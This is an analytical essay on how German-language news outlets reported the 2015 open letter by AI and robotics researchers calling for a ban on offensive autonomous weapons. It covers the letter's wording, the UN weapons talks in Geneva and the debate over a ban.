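# German "Killerroboter" coverage of the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons

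## The open letter of July 2015 and what German readers already knew

"Autonomous Weapons: An Open Letter from AI & Robotics Researchers" is a four-paragraph public appeal for a ban on weapons that choose and attack their targets without a human. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) presented it on 28 July 2015 at a conference in Buenos Aires. Its signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. German-language media reported the appeal widely, often using the word *Killerroboter* (killer robots). That summer, German diplomats were chairing United Nations talks in Geneva on the same weapons. Germany's governing parties had also promised in their coalition agreement to work for the weapons' *Ächtung*, which can mean a ban or something much weaker.

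### What the letter asks for

The letter, reprinted by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2015), defines autonomous weapons as weapons that "select and engage targets without human intervention". Its example is an armed quadcopter that can search for people who meet criteria fixed in advance and kill them. The definition excludes cruise missiles. It also excludes remotely piloted drones, because humans make all the targeting decisions for them, so the letter was not about the American drone strikes that newspapers had covered heavily for a decade.

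The signatories hold that deployment is feasible, practically if not legally, within "years, not decades". This claim concerns what engineers could do, not what any army had already fielded, although Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the organisers, thought the gap between the two was small. In an NPR interview carried by GBH (2015), Russell described sentry robots on the border between the two Koreas that can track a person two miles away. In one mode a human must approve the shot, and in another the machine fires by itself.

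The signatories want a ban mainly to prevent an arms race. If one major military power pushes ahead with autonomous weapons, they expect the others to follow. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons don't require costly, hard-to-obtain materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. They would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach the black market, where they could be bought by terrorists, dictators who want tighter control of their population, and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. A shorter second argument concerns AI research itself. Most chemists and biologists have no wish to build chemical or biological weapons and have supported the treaties against them. The signatories write that most AI researchers likewise don't want to build AI weapons and fear a public backlash if others do.

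The letter is a one-page appeal and presents no evidence. It concedes that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce the owner's casualties, but says this would also make it easier to go to war. It omits two arguments that took up much of the Geneva debate: that a machine could not obey the laws of war, and that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity.

The signatories call for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" in the letter's last sentence. They explain none of these qualifiers, though each one matters. "Offensive" makes the request narrower than the definition at the top of the letter. This made a difference for Germany because the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, had bought two MANTIS systems in 2009, guns that protect a camp against incoming rockets and mortar shells. Marcel Dickow (2015) explained in *Robotik* that once a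 crew has armed MANTIS, it works on its own, and the human can only watch and, if necessary, veto. A ban on offensive weapons would presumably not cover MANTIS. Hans-Jörg Kreowski and Aaron Lye, writing in FIfF-Kommunikation (2015), the journal of a German association of computer scientists for peace, welcomed the letter but objected to the word "offensive". They wrote that defensive autonomous weapons raise the same problems, and that with many weapons nobody can tell defence from attack.

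The letter also has no addressee and does not mention the United Nations or any government. Statements at the time by people around the appeal make clear that it was meant for the UN. For example, an article by one signatory in The Conversation, published with the letter, presents it as a call on the UN to support a ban. A German reporter who wrote that researchers were appealing to the UN was therefore right about the intention, although the letter does not say this. The phrase "killer robot" does not appear in the letter either.

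### Who stood behind it, and how many signed

The letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH. He announced it with Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit that works on risks from new technology, played a supporting role. Its co-founder Max Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* that FLI had "helped organize" the appeal. The letter's web page, *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), gives FLI's tasks as hosting, checking signatures and managing the list, and refers journalists to Walsh. Hawking and Musk signed the letter, as they had another open letter on AI in January 2015, which focused more on the technology's benefits.

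FLI released the letter on Monday 27 July, and *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons* (Huddleston, 2015) reported it that afternoon. The press conference followed on 28 July, but articles dated 27 July are not misdated.

The number of signatures also changed over time. The Conversation reported more than 1,000 researchers at release. On 29 July Tegmark counted over 1,700 researchers in AI and robotics and over 11,000 other people. Kreowski and Lye give over 2,400 researchers and almost 14,000 others for 30 July. Stop Killer Robots later gave an undated count of 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others. This count is probably from 2015, since Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) gives 3,037 researchers by 15 January 2016. The web page now shows 34,378 signatures in all.

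Press reports of "more than 1,000 researchers" were correct on the first day but badly out of date by the end of the week. Roughly 20,000 people signed that year, but only about one in seven were specialists, so a headline about 20,000 AI researchers would have been wrong on any date. German academics also signed. *Autonome Waffen könnten die Kalaschnikows von morgen werden* (2015), in the Berlin monthly Blätter, prints an excerpt from the list of signatories that includes four computer scientists from the University of Bremen alone, among them Kreowski.

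### The talks in Geneva

Walsh wanted the letter to "help move the UN talks along", according to Communications of the ACM (2015), a computing magazine. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty through which states ban or restrict conventional weapons that are needlessly cruel or strike indiscriminately. Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich and a member of a network of academics critical of military robots, explained to German readers how the convention works in Global Governance Spotlight in 2014. It provides a general framework, and the rules for particular weapons are in separate protocols, five of which were in force at the time. To add a sixth, the member states (then 117) must first agree to discuss the matter, then to negotiate, and finally on a text. They decide by consensus, so a single government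 can stop the process.

The CCW has a mixed record. Its Protocol IV bans blinding laser weapons and came into force in 1998, before any army had used them on a battlefield. Campaigners against autonomous weapons take it as their model. The CCW produced no ban on anti-personnel mines, so opponents of mines secured the Ottawa Convention of 1997 outside it. CCW negotiations on cluster munitions ended without a result. Sauer reported that people fear good ideas die quietly in the convention. He also noted that the laser ban might be a poor precedent, because autonomous weapons matter far more to armies and countless university laboratories and companies work on the same technology for civilian ends.

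Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) came onto the diplomatic agenda in November 2013. Delegates from 87 states attended the first meeting, from 13 to 16 May 2014. No state defended the weapons outright, though the Czech Republic, Israel and the United States saw possible advantages in them. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Vatican called for a ban. The delegates could not agree on a definition, but many accepted one key feature, the capacity "to select and engage a target without human intervention". Wegmann (2014) quotes this phrase from the draft report in *Autonomie unbemannter Waffensysteme*, a paper from Hamburg's peace research institute. The open letter's definition is almost identical to it.

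The phrase "meaningful human control" came from this setting as well. Non-governmental organisations had brought it to Geneva as an alternative to the American formula of "appropriate" human involvement, because a government might decide that in some situations no involvement was appropriate. Many states, including Germany, adopted the phrase. According to Sauer, it means that a human operator needs enough information about the target, control over the weapon and some idea of its effects. It was unclear how much of that judgement software could take over, and Sauer called the phrase an empty signifier, a term whose meaning the parties would still fight over. The letter's request therefore depended on a standard that the diplomats had adopted before agreeing what it required. They had met again in April 2015 and were to decide in November whether to continue.

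### Three German words

*Killerroboter* directly translates the campaigners' "killer robot". Sauer presented it in 2014 as the opponents' name for autonomous weapons, and the signatory in The Conversation called the English phrase colloquial. The word has since become ordinary. In 2024, a speaker in the Austrian Parliament referred to autonomous weapons simply as "sogenannte Killerroboter" (so-called killer robots). The word refers to the right weapons, but it hardly makes people picture a quadcopter.

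*Kampfroboter* (combat robot) sounds more sober than *Killerroboter* but is further from the letter's meaning. Dickow defines a military robot as any machine that gathers and processes data about its surroundings and acts on those surroundings, whether or not a human controls it remotely. A *Kampfroboter* may therefore be remotely controlled, whereas the letter's signatories expressly excluded remotely piloted drones.

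*Ächtung* is the most troublesome word, because it can mean either a legal prohibition or a collective condemnation that binds nobody. The noun comes from the old legal practice of outlawing a person. Kreowski and Lye use *ächten* and *verbieten* (to forbid) interchangeably. The anti-militarist research group IMI (2019) treats *Ächtung* as the stronger demand when it writes of states that favour regulation "oder gar eine Ächtung" (or even an *Ächtung*). But a government can also promise *Ächtung* and mean a declaration. According to Blätter, Germany and France later worked in the CCW for a non-binding code of conduct or a statement of political intent, not a ban. The letter's English word, "ban", doesn't have this non-binding sense. Translating it as *Ächtung* was defensible, but it left German readers unable to tell whether the researchers wanted more than the German government did.

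### Before July 2015

Readers of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ) had read most of the letter's argument in 2012, when the paper published Frank Rieger's long interview with the American novelist Daniel Suarez, whose thriller *Kill Decision* is about swarms of autonomous drones. The German text, which the lawyers' peace association IALANA keeps online, already uses the words *Killerdrohnen* and *Kampfroboter*. Suarez foresaw an arms race in cheap machines made from parts anyone can buy. He gave three reasons why humans would stop taking part in the decision to kill: drones film far more than people can watch, an enemy can jam a remote control link, and a state can deny having sent a machine that flies by itself.

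That last point led to Suarez's main worry, which the letter does not mention. He feared an age of "anonymous war", in which the victim does not know whom to strike back at and deterrence fails. Even a captured drone would prove little, he said, because everybody's components come from China. He proposed international treaties that explicitly protect ordinary citizens as well as heads of state, but he did not ask for a complete ban. He expected lethal autonomous drones to appear sooner or later, so he wanted law-abiding states to have the best ones and the best legal rules for their use.

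In the years between, the German argument was largely about drones with a human at the controls. The Bundeswehr flew leased, unarmed Heron 1 reconnaissance drones in Afghanistan, and politicians disputed whether it should have armed ones. Experts disagreed on the purchase at a Bundestag hearing in June 2014. Supporters mainly argued that armed drones would protect German soldiers. Sauer opened his paper that year by remarking that drones dominated public discussion of military technology. Readers who had followed the drone dispute could easily have mistaken the letter for another protest against combat drones. Kreowski and Lye, who sympathised with the letter, suggested extending the Ächtung to remotely controlled weapons as well.

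Dickow's study appeared in June 2015, a few weeks before the letter. Its publisher, the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), is a Berlin institute that advises the federal government and the Bundestag, and Dickow led its research group on security policy. He expected autonomy to arrive gradually through assistance systems, which sift data for an operator and offer a choice of actions, until the human merely supervises. Around 45 states had programmes for military robots. The signatories in Buenos Aires asked whether humanity should start an arms race, but Dickow already saw one taking shape between China and the United States. He also thought defensive systems could drive it, since only a faster, autonomous attacker can beat an autonomous defence. If he was right, the letter's restriction to offensive weapons leaves out part of the problem.

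Dickow advised the German government and the Bundestag to define which autonomous functions are unacceptable and to apply that definition to the whole weapon system, because otherwise a manufacturer could move the decision to fire into another component. They should then debate a unilateral moratorium on armed robots, including armed drones as a preliminary stage. Abroad, he proposed that Germany persuade its EU partners, starting with France, to support similar moratoria and a code of conduct, and that it agree on confidence-building measures with allies as well as with China and Russia. He also recommended a seventh CCW protocol that would outlaw (*ächtet*) the machine's decision to use force. He thought such a protocol could hardly go beyond a ban on use and that every suspected breach would need its own investigation, so he also wanted Germany to seek a general treaty at the United Nations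 prohibiting the weapons themselves. He considered an American signature unlikely but thought the treaty worth having because it could establish a norm over time.

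## How German-language news reported the letter

The fullest record of the coverage is *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (Pattillo, 2015), which Robert Pattillo, an intern at Human Rights Watch, compiled for the campaign Stop Killer Robots. It lists 1,821 articles from 10 July to 25 August 2015. Pattillo counted 66 articles in German, compared with 594 in English, 326 in Spanish and 180 in French. Russian and Chinese also had more articles than German, which ranked sixth with under 4% of the total.

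That ranking means little, because English and Spanish are used in far more countries than German is, and the conference took place in Buenos Aires. The English section is also padded. It opens with stories about a question-and-answer session Hawking was to hold on Reddit, some of them dated 24 July, three days before FLI released the letter. Pattillo lists 18 reprints under one such story from a Canadian newspaper group.

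The German section contains 67 entries, not 66. Sixteen come from outside Germany (nine from Austria, four from Switzerland and three from Luxembourg), and one of the Luxembourg entries is in French. Judging by their titles, at least two entries are about something else. One is a tribute to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak on his 65th birthday, and the other is a local radio item about an arms deal in a far-right network, exposed by a group named Autonome Antifa. Pattillo does not explain how he searched, but a search for *autonom* and *Waffen* would produce this mistake.

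The list is also incomplete. It omits, for example, a 28 July report by the Austrian start-up magazine brutkasten. It covers only web pages, not print or broadcast, and does not show how many people read them. An item in an automated news ticker counts as much as an article in *Bild*, Germany's biggest tabloid. For the German entries, Pattillo gives only page titles and links. The titles are good evidence of which words editors chose, but much weaker evidence of what the articles contained.

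### The words in the titles

The table covers all 67 entries. A title counts once for each term it contains, in any grammatical form and with or without a hyphen. Related compounds such as *Kampfdrohnen* (combat drones) do not count. In the third column, titles with the same wording count as one, even if they differ in outlet name, Austrian spelling or opening keywords.

| Term | Titles | Different wordings | Some of the outlets |
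|---|---|---|---|
| *Kampfroboter* | 21 | 17 | FAZ, Bild, Handelsblatt, Tagesspiegel, Der Standard |
| *autonome Waffen* or *Waffensysteme* | 12 | 11 | Spiegel Online, Süddeutsche Zeitung, heise online, Computerwoche |
| *Killerroboter* or *Killer-Roboter* | 11 | 9 | Zeit and Welt news tickers, Deutsche Welle, Wirtschaftswoche, neues deutschland |

One title, on Zeit Online's own article, contains both *Kampfroboter* and *autonome Waffensysteme*, so it counts twice. Another 24 titles contain none of the three terms. They use "deadly robots" (n-tv), "robot weapons" (Der Westen) or "soldier robots" (Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten), or name no weapon.

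*Killerroboter* was the least common of the three terms in July and August 2015, and *Kampfroboter* was by far the most common. Two of the eleven *Killerroboter* titles may not be about the letter. One, from the online magazine Telepolis, is about a "philosophising killer robot" from Google's laboratories, and the other is the title of a Focus video of a machine gun that fires by itself.

Both serious and sensational outlets used *Kampfroboter* and the harsher *Killer-Roboter*. *Kampfroboter* appeared in *Bild* and the FAZ. *Killer-Roboter* appeared in the Austrian tabloid *Krone*, at Deutsche Welle (DW), Germany's international broadcaster, and in a business weekly. The left-wing daily *neues deutschland*, the only outlet on the list to write the word without a hyphen, used it in the slogan "Stoppt die Killerroboter!" (Stop the killer robots!), which is nearly the campaign's name. Twelve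 titles used *autonome Waffen*, the term closest to the letter's wording. Half of them were from the computing press, and none were Austrian or Swiss.

Three of the eleven *Killerroboter* titles put the word in quotation marks to present it as someone else's term. No editor put quotation marks around *Kampfroboter*, although it was the less exact term. By October some of this caution had gone. Brimmers (2015), in the article *Rechnende Colts* for the weekly *Jungle World*, introduced a discussion of the dangers of *Killerroboter* without quotation marks. The article also got FLI's name wrong.

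### How much came from the agencies

Pattillo notes that many outlets worldwide ran versions of stories by the news agencies AP and AFP. Both agencies used the campaigners' phrase "killer robots" in English. It appears in both of the 28 July stories that make up AFP's *No sci-fi joke* (2015), a short one from Paris and a longer one from Buenos Aires. In AP's *Say no to Skynet* (2015), which an American trade site ran under that title, the wording is "so-called 'killer robots'".

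Some of the German titles clearly share a source. The tickers of Zeit and Welt and the Austrian site Vorarlberg Online all reported that scientists from around the world were demanding the *Ächtung* of "Killer-Robotern". The Welt title still begins with the kind of keywords agencies use to sort their stories ("D-USA-Großbritannien-Forschung-Waffen"). AFP's German service is a plausible source, given AFP's English wording, but the list doesn't include the source.

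*Kampfroboter* also spread by copying. Three Swiss newspaper sites ran the same title with the same story number in the link, so these were one article. The *Sächsische Zeitung* and a Bavarian regional site shared a second title, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik and a blog about 3D television shared a third. In total, seven of the 21 *Kampfroboter* titles were copied, compared with three of the eleven *Killerroboter* titles. Agency copy therefore doesn't explain why one word was more common than the other.

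Most editors seem to have picked their own noun, perhaps without much thought. The *Tiroler Tageszeitung* wrote that leading researchers were warning of an arms race "mit Killer-Robotern". The *Sächsische Zeitung* used almost the same sentence, but with researchers warning of an arms race "bei Kampfrobotern". Identical headlines can only show that headlines were copied, however, and an editor may well have put a new headline on an agency text and left the rest unchanged.

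### A warning without the ban

Whether headline writers presented the letter as an expression of worry or as a demand probably mattered more than their use of "Killerroboter". In 21 of the 67 titles, somebody "warns". In another 22, somebody demands action against the weapons: 14 use *Verbot* (prohibition) or *verbieten* (prohibit), and eight use *Ächtung*, which leaves open whether the researchers wanted a binding ban. No title combines a warning with a demand.

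German-language news outlets may have had to translate the letter themselves. Blätter reprinted it in English, and the anti-militarist group IMI quoted it in English, which suggests that no German version was widely available at the time. The Future of Life Institute now links to a German translation from the letter's page.

The letter calls for a ban in its final sentence, but two news stories about it do not mention one. AFP's short story from Paris ends with an earlier sentence from the letter, on how AI could make battlefields safer, and introduces it with the words "the letter concluded". DW's *Tech experts warn against 'killer robots'* (2015), from the broadcaster's English service, ends with the same sentence, introduced the same way.

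In Austria, brutkasten's *Hawking, Musk und 1000 Wissenschaftler warnen vor AI-“Kalaschnikows von morgen* (2015) also presented the letter's second-to-last sentence, on AI's great potential to help humanity, as its closing one. Although IMI campaigns against armaments, its *Prominente gegen Automatisierung* (2015) left out what the signatories were asking for. It described the letter as criticising the development of autonomous weapons, and its quotation breaks off before the final paragraph.

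Only AFP's longer story from Buenos Aires reports the letter's call for a ban, including the terms "offensive" and "meaningful human control". It also mentions the talks between governments and the earlier ban on blinding lasers, but not Germany's part in the talks.

Five texts are far too few to estimate how often this happened, and three of them are in English. The 22 titles with *Verbot* or *Ächtung* show that many outlets did report the demand. But a report that said only that some scientists were worried did not state their position, so its readers could not have compared that position with the German government's.

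### Drones and remote control

Three German headlines mention drones, although the signatories excluded remotely piloted ones. Focus Online wrote of "Killer-Drohnen" (killer drones) that would soon kill people by themselves, and t-online of "autonomen Kampfdrohnen" (autonomous combat drones). Both are defensible, because the letter's own example is an armed quadcopter that finds its own victims, which is a drone. The computer magazine *CHIP* was less accurate with "Verbot für Drohnen und Quadcopter" (ban on drones and quadcopters), which, taken literally, would include toy drones. The second half of its headline, on stopping autonomous weapons, partly corrects this.

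AFP made the opposite mistake. It told readers that these robots were unlike drones, "which require a human hand in their action". This was true of the drones flying over Afghanistan at the time, but not of the armed quadcopter that the letter gave as an example of an autonomous weapon.

*Kampfroboter* caused a less visible problem of scope, since a combat robot may have a human at the controls. Of the 21 headlines with the word, seven also contain *autonom*, and four describe the robots as "intelligent". The remaining ten, including those in the FAZ, *Bild*, Handelsblatt and Tagesspiegel, do not indicate that the machines would choose their own targets. From these headlines, readers used to the drone dispute had little reason to think the subject was new, though the articles may have explained this in the first line.

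### Famous names and wrong numbers

Excluding the birthday tribute, 20 of the 67 titles name Hawking, Wozniak, Musk or the linguist Noam Chomsky. Hawking appears in 16. None names Stuart Russell or Toby Walsh, who announced the letter. Sputnik, the 3D television blog and the technology site GIGA credited the demand to Wozniak alone. *Wired*'s German edition called the text "Elon Musks Brief" (Elon Musk's letter) in a title reporting that a German professor had also signed it.

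The letter made the news in large part because famous people had signed it, and naming Hawking in a headline was not an error. But the headlines obscured the unusual fact that the people asking for a ban worked in the field themselves. Many titles refer to "researchers" or "experts", which could mean physicists as well as roboticists. Only two make clear that AI specialists were speaking. ZDNet used "AI-Experten", and heise online ran "KI-Forscher und Tech-Prominenz fordern Verbot autonomer Waffen" (AI researchers and tech celebrities demand ban on autonomous weapons). The heise title is the most accurate on the list because it gives both groups of signatories in the right order, the demand, and the correct name for the weapons.

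The news agencies AP and AFP had set the pattern by opening their reports with Hawking and Wozniak. AFP also attributed the letter to "around 1,000 top technology chiefs", which wrongly suggested that the signatories were all company bosses. DW repeated the mistake with "around 1,000 global tech chiefs", although a line above its report referred to 1,000 "leading scientists". AFP quoted Walsh only well down its longer story, as a voice "a touch more moderate" than the rest, and gave no indication that he was one of the organisers. Blätter reprinted the whole letter but still headed it as an open letter by Hawking, Chomsky (misspelled) and many others.

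Reports differed on the number of signatories. On 28 July, AP reported that 700 researchers and more than 600 other experts had signed. If that split is right, the "more than 1,000 researchers" in many first-day reports and in brutkasten was a total for both groups.

IMI got the number of specialists who signed the letter wrong. On 30 July it reported more than 13,000 specialists in robotics and AI, plus over 11,000 others. The day before, Tegmark had counted over 1,700 specialists and over 11,000 others. IMI probably mistook the total for the number of specialists and then counted the others again. The error makes support among specialists look more than seven times as large as it was.

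### Terminators

The signatories worried about what people would do with autonomous weapons, and did not suggest that machines would turn on humanity. Four German-language titles refer to the *Terminator* films, in which machines do turn on humanity. RT Deutsch used "Terminator-Robotern", Handelsblatt "Terminator-Armee" and Luxembourg's *Tageblatt* "Achtung vor dem Terminator" (Beware of the Terminator). The humanist news service hpd asked in its title whether the T-800, the robot Arnold Schwarzenegger plays, can save humanity, but that article may be about the films alone. *Vice* called the weapons "superintelligente", a word for AI far beyond human ability, though a quadcopter that can recognise a face does not need such AI.

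Respectable outlets also used *Terminator* imagery. The public radio station Deutschlandradio Kultur interviewed a pioneer of German AI research about the letter. The interview page, known from a blog's machine translation, *Autonomous weapon systems “Science has the technology for long in …* (2015), has a photograph from *Terminator 2* at the top and opens with a comparison to the films. AFP wrote that the automated killing machine of the *Terminator* films was moving from fiction to reality "according to the scientists". The scientists had written that autonomous weapons were feasible within years and had not mentioned any film.

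A film still is an easy way to explain a machine that kills without orders, and by itself it does little to mislead readers. The brutkasten report could mislead them more. It opens with the fear that humans will become slaves of their own invention and perhaps be wiped out by it, and it doesn't mention the letter until halfway through. The magazine correctly attributes these fears to Hawking, not to the letter, and calls weapons a "new scenario". But anyone who stopped reading early would have thought the news was about these fears rather than autonomous weapons.

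Hawking's other activities made the mix-up easy. He had signed an open letter on AI in general that January, had recently warned at a conference about computers overtaking humans, and was taking questions on Reddit that week, as brutkasten noted in a postscript. Even Ricardo Rodriguez, an AI researcher at the University of Buenos Aires whom AFP asked for a second opinion, mostly replied to things Hawking had said elsewhere. He objected that Hawking believed in an approaching robot apocalypse and in AI competing with human intelligence. He did contradict the letter when he added that "we are far from making killer military robots".

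The picture gallery beside DW's English report combined nearly all of these confusions in six captions. It begins with Hawking's knack for drawing attention to a debate and Musk's view of AI as the greatest threat to human existence, then moves to a feature film about a robot with feelings, a crashed test aircraft, the Eurofighter and a four-legged machine that carries loads. According to the last caption, the "entire AI community" is seeking ethical guidelines and perhaps political regulation for how machines can be programmed. The signatories spoke only for themselves and had asked for something much narrower, a ban on one class of weapon.

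## Arguments for and against a ban in German interviews and commentary

Deutschlandradio Kultur interviewed the AI pioneer Wolfgang Bibel, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Darmstadt who had signed the letter, and ran the interview beneath a still from *Terminator 2*. A blog's machine translation, *Autonomous weapon systems “Science has the technology for long in …*, gives his name as "Wolfgang Bible", but his main points are clear. Bibel said that science already had the technology, so the open question was what people would do with it. He said the military was very interested and that terrorist groups such as Islamic State might get hold of the weapons. He wanted to tell the public what could be coming while there was still time to put the technology to better use, and he called for an international convention to outlaw the weapons.

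He went further than the letter's signatories, who had put deployment some years away and named no legal instrument. His argument is weakened by the fact that Islamic State does not sign conventions. The letter contains a possible answer. Terrorists have Kalashnikovs because states mass-produced them, so a treaty that stopped states from mass-producing autonomous weapons would also reduce the supply to the black market. This would work only as long as terrorists couldn't build the weapons themselves.

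Several newspapers ran opinion pieces that week. Pattillo's list includes "Die Weltgemeinschaft sollte Kampfroboter ächten" (The world community should outlaw combat robots) in the Tagesspiegel and Sven Frohwein's comment "Vision einer düsteren Zukunft" (Vision of a bleak future) in the regional daily WAZ. The FAZ ran "Die Waffen nieder!" (Lay down your arms!), which is also the title of Bertha von Suttner's pacifist novel of 1889. None of the 67 German entries has a title against a ban. Titles are poor evidence of what a writer argued, but an editor with an article contradicting Stephen Hawking would have had good reason to advertise that in the title.

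The fullest German account of the supporters' reasoning came in October, when Brimmers interviewed two academics in Britain for *Jungle World*. One was Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing who had signed the letter and worked with ICRAC, a committee of experts on robot arms control. Bishop disagreed with Musk that AI was the greatest threat to human existence and was more afraid of artificial stupidity. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon had reacted to each other until a new copy of a textbook on flies cost almost $24 million, while a used one was available for $35. Trading algorithms had escalated similarly in the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, too fast for anyone to step in. Bishop worried about what two armies of such programs would do.

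Bishop's other example was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 refused to believe a computer warning of an American missile attack. (The article places this during the NATO exercise Able Archer, which took place some weeks later.) Bishop worried that autonomous weapons would work badly no matter who used them. None of this is in the letter, whose signatories worried about effective weapons in the wrong hands.

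### Supporters who found the letter too narrow

Kreowski had also signed the letter, but he and his co-author, Lye, disputed much of it. They accepted that weapons would soon select and attack targets without a direct human order, but considered such weapons intelligent and autonomous only in a technical sense. People design the learning algorithms, the rules and the decision procedures, so human involvement has only moved to an earlier stage. If the programmer has made part of the decision in advance, nobody can excuse themselves by saying that the machine decided.

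They objected to the phrase "third revolution in warfare", which the signatories had borrowed, and complained that people now called almost everything a revolution or a game-changer, whether cyberwarfare, drones or autonomous weapons. They saw autonomous weapons as one more step in a long line of ever more perfidious methods of killing, and didn't think it mattered much whether that step was evolutionary or revolutionary.

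They agreed with the signatories that low cost and easily obtained materials made the weapons attractive, but suspected that the attraction also came from the wars of the day, in which one side flew drones over places without air defences. They thought autonomous weapons might be completely useless against an equally advanced opponent. The war in Ukraine has since been a partial test of that claim. *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?*, an article on the Arms Control Association's site, describes early drone equivalents of "killer robots" as devastating in Ukraine and Gaza, though still largely under human control. Drones in general have proved very useful in Ukraine, even though both sides have air defences and jam radio links. The war may even have strengthened the case for autonomy, since a drone that needs no radio link is harder to jam.

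Lastly, Kreowski and Lye objected that a ban alone would not be enough. They wanted an appeal to developers as well as to the United Nations, because armies depend on people to develop their technology. One research centre soon did roughly what they had in mind. Brimmers reports that in September 2015 the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines became the first AI research centre to pledge not to help develop military technology.

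German institutes were moving the other way, according to Christoph Marischka of the Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI, 2015). The title of his article, *Niemand hat die Absicht, autonome Roboter zu bewaffnen* (Nobody has any intention of arming autonomous robots), echoes the East German leader Walter Ulbricht's assurance, two months before the Berlin Wall went up, that nobody intended to build one. Marischka's main example was a NATO conference in Bonn on intelligence and autonomy in robotics. The organisers asked for papers on where civilian solutions fell short of military requirements and how to transfer the most promising ones to the armed forces. Their reason was that soldiers have trouble steering unmanned systems from a distance in dense cities.

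A researcher from the Fraunhofer institute FKIE in Bonn chaired the programme committee. FKIE had grown out of a research society that worked almost exclusively on defence and drew its basic funding from the defence ministry. Its director also headed a department at the University of Bonn. In one experiment, researchers from the institute and the university mounted a camera on a robot, which told people apart by clothing, hair colour and skin colour and followed them by itself. FKIE had also tracked speedboats a few metres long from four kilometres away, using echoes from mobile phone masts.

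Marischka conceded that neither the conference nor FKIE openly contemplated letting a machine decide to fire. He argued that the researchers' talk of "tracking" and "identification" concealed the purpose of all military reconnaissance, and that machines already chose and prepared the information that someone far away used to decide to kill. His evidence shows publicly funded research on finding and following people, but not a plan to arm the robots, and with the Ulbricht joke he insinuated more than he proved. But he identified a real gap in the letter, whose signatories wrote that most AI researchers have no interest in building AI weapons. A researcher can sincerely say this while building most of the parts for such weapons.

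### The case for robots

In July 2014, a year before the open letter, a German newspaper essay contrasted the views of Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey. Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, opposed a ban. Sharkey, a robotics professor in Sheffield, had co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

Arkin argued on moral grounds that robots lack the feelings that drive soldiers to take revenge, torture, pillage and rape. With funding from the US defense department, he was studying how to program robots to obey the laws of war, which require attackers to spare civilians and keep incidental harm in proportion to the military gain. He thought this was possible under quite specific conditions, such as when terrorists are hiding in a building. A commander could send in a robot that fires only after someone has fired at it, because a robot can take risks that nobody would ask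 of a soldier. Arkin said that anyone who banned the research too early would have blood on their hands.

Sharkey replied by describing a nightmare in which a little girl runs towards a robot soldier, holding out an ice cream, and the robot mistakes it for a weapon and shoots her. He believed that no robot would ever distinguish reliably between fighters and the innocent, and that more unexpected things happen on a battlefield than anyone can program for. He also asked whether the commander, the manufacturer or the inventor would be responsible if a robot bombed a school. Like Bishop, he told the story of the Amazon textbook to show what competing algorithms can do.

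The philosopher Andreas Matthias had rejected Arkin's approach even more firmly. In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, he said that one could justify using autonomous war robots only in an alternative universe. In the 2014 essay, the physicist Jürgen Altmann of TU Dortmund argued that Arkin's robots would make it easier to go to war even if they worked perfectly. The essay cited the 2011 intervention in Libya, for which President Obama had not thought he needed Congress's approval because no American soldiers were risking their lives.

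The signatories had conceded Arkin's point about casualties in half a sentence and answered it with Altmann's. They based their case on the arms race. Altmann later told the Bundestag in a written statement that strategic stability had played only a very small part in the Geneva meetings, so the signatories and the diplomats were to some extent debating different issues.

German reports on the letter carried very little of Arkin's side. DW's English report covered it in one clause, on robots saving lives on the battlefield. DW's German interview of 30 July was titled "Bewaffnete autonome Roboter sind machbar" (Armed autonomous robots are feasible), which is the letter's premise. The public radio station SWR2 asked in the title of a discussion programme how dangerous the weapons were, which left the matter open. In the United States, by contrast, the Philadelphia station WHYY had Arkin on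 air the week after the letter, in *Killer robots*, with a spokesman for the campaign.

The best German version of the sceptical case after the letter is again in *Jungle World*. Brimmers summarises the view of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, that when machines fight machines, there is less room for emotion, the shooting is more precise and fewer people die at the front. Dan O'Hara, the other academic in the article, found this incredibly naive. He said machines would seldom meet other machines, because nearly all recent wars had pitted an overwhelming military power against guerrillas or insurgents. Bishop disputed the premise about emotion, saying that many of history's worst atrocities happened when people behaved like machines. Arkin was thinking of the soldier who runs amok and Bishop of the one who follows orders, and a robot without feelings would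 clearly be an improvement only on the first.

### Can a machine tell a civilian from a fighter?

Arkin and Sharkey disagreed less on this than they seemed to. In Arkin's example, the robot in the building doesn't have to recognise a fighter because it waits until somebody shoots. This is a clever way to avoid the judgement Sharkey thought impossible, but it is not evidence that a machine can make that judgement.

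Lieutenant Colonel Jörg Wellbrink of the Bundeswehr's planning office thought machines could not see well enough. He said in 2014 that face recognition worked in the laboratory but failed if the person pulled a face, and was hopeless with a fighter who hadn't shaved for days. Engineers have long since solved that problem. Sharkey's objection still holds, because even perfect face recognition cannot show whether a person is fighting, surrendering or carrying something harmless.

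Experience since then has mostly come from easier settings. In *Disarmament in Times of War*, an interview for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, the roboticist Ryan Gariepy observed that machines have to some degree long made life-and-death decisions where there are no civilians. He finds it harder for them to judge collateral damage and proportionate force when civilians are present. In May 2025, DW reported in *Autonomous weapons* that humans still had the final say. If so, the wars in Ukraine and Gaza have not yet tested Arkin's claim, because nobody has a record of how often machines choose wrongly among civilians without human control.

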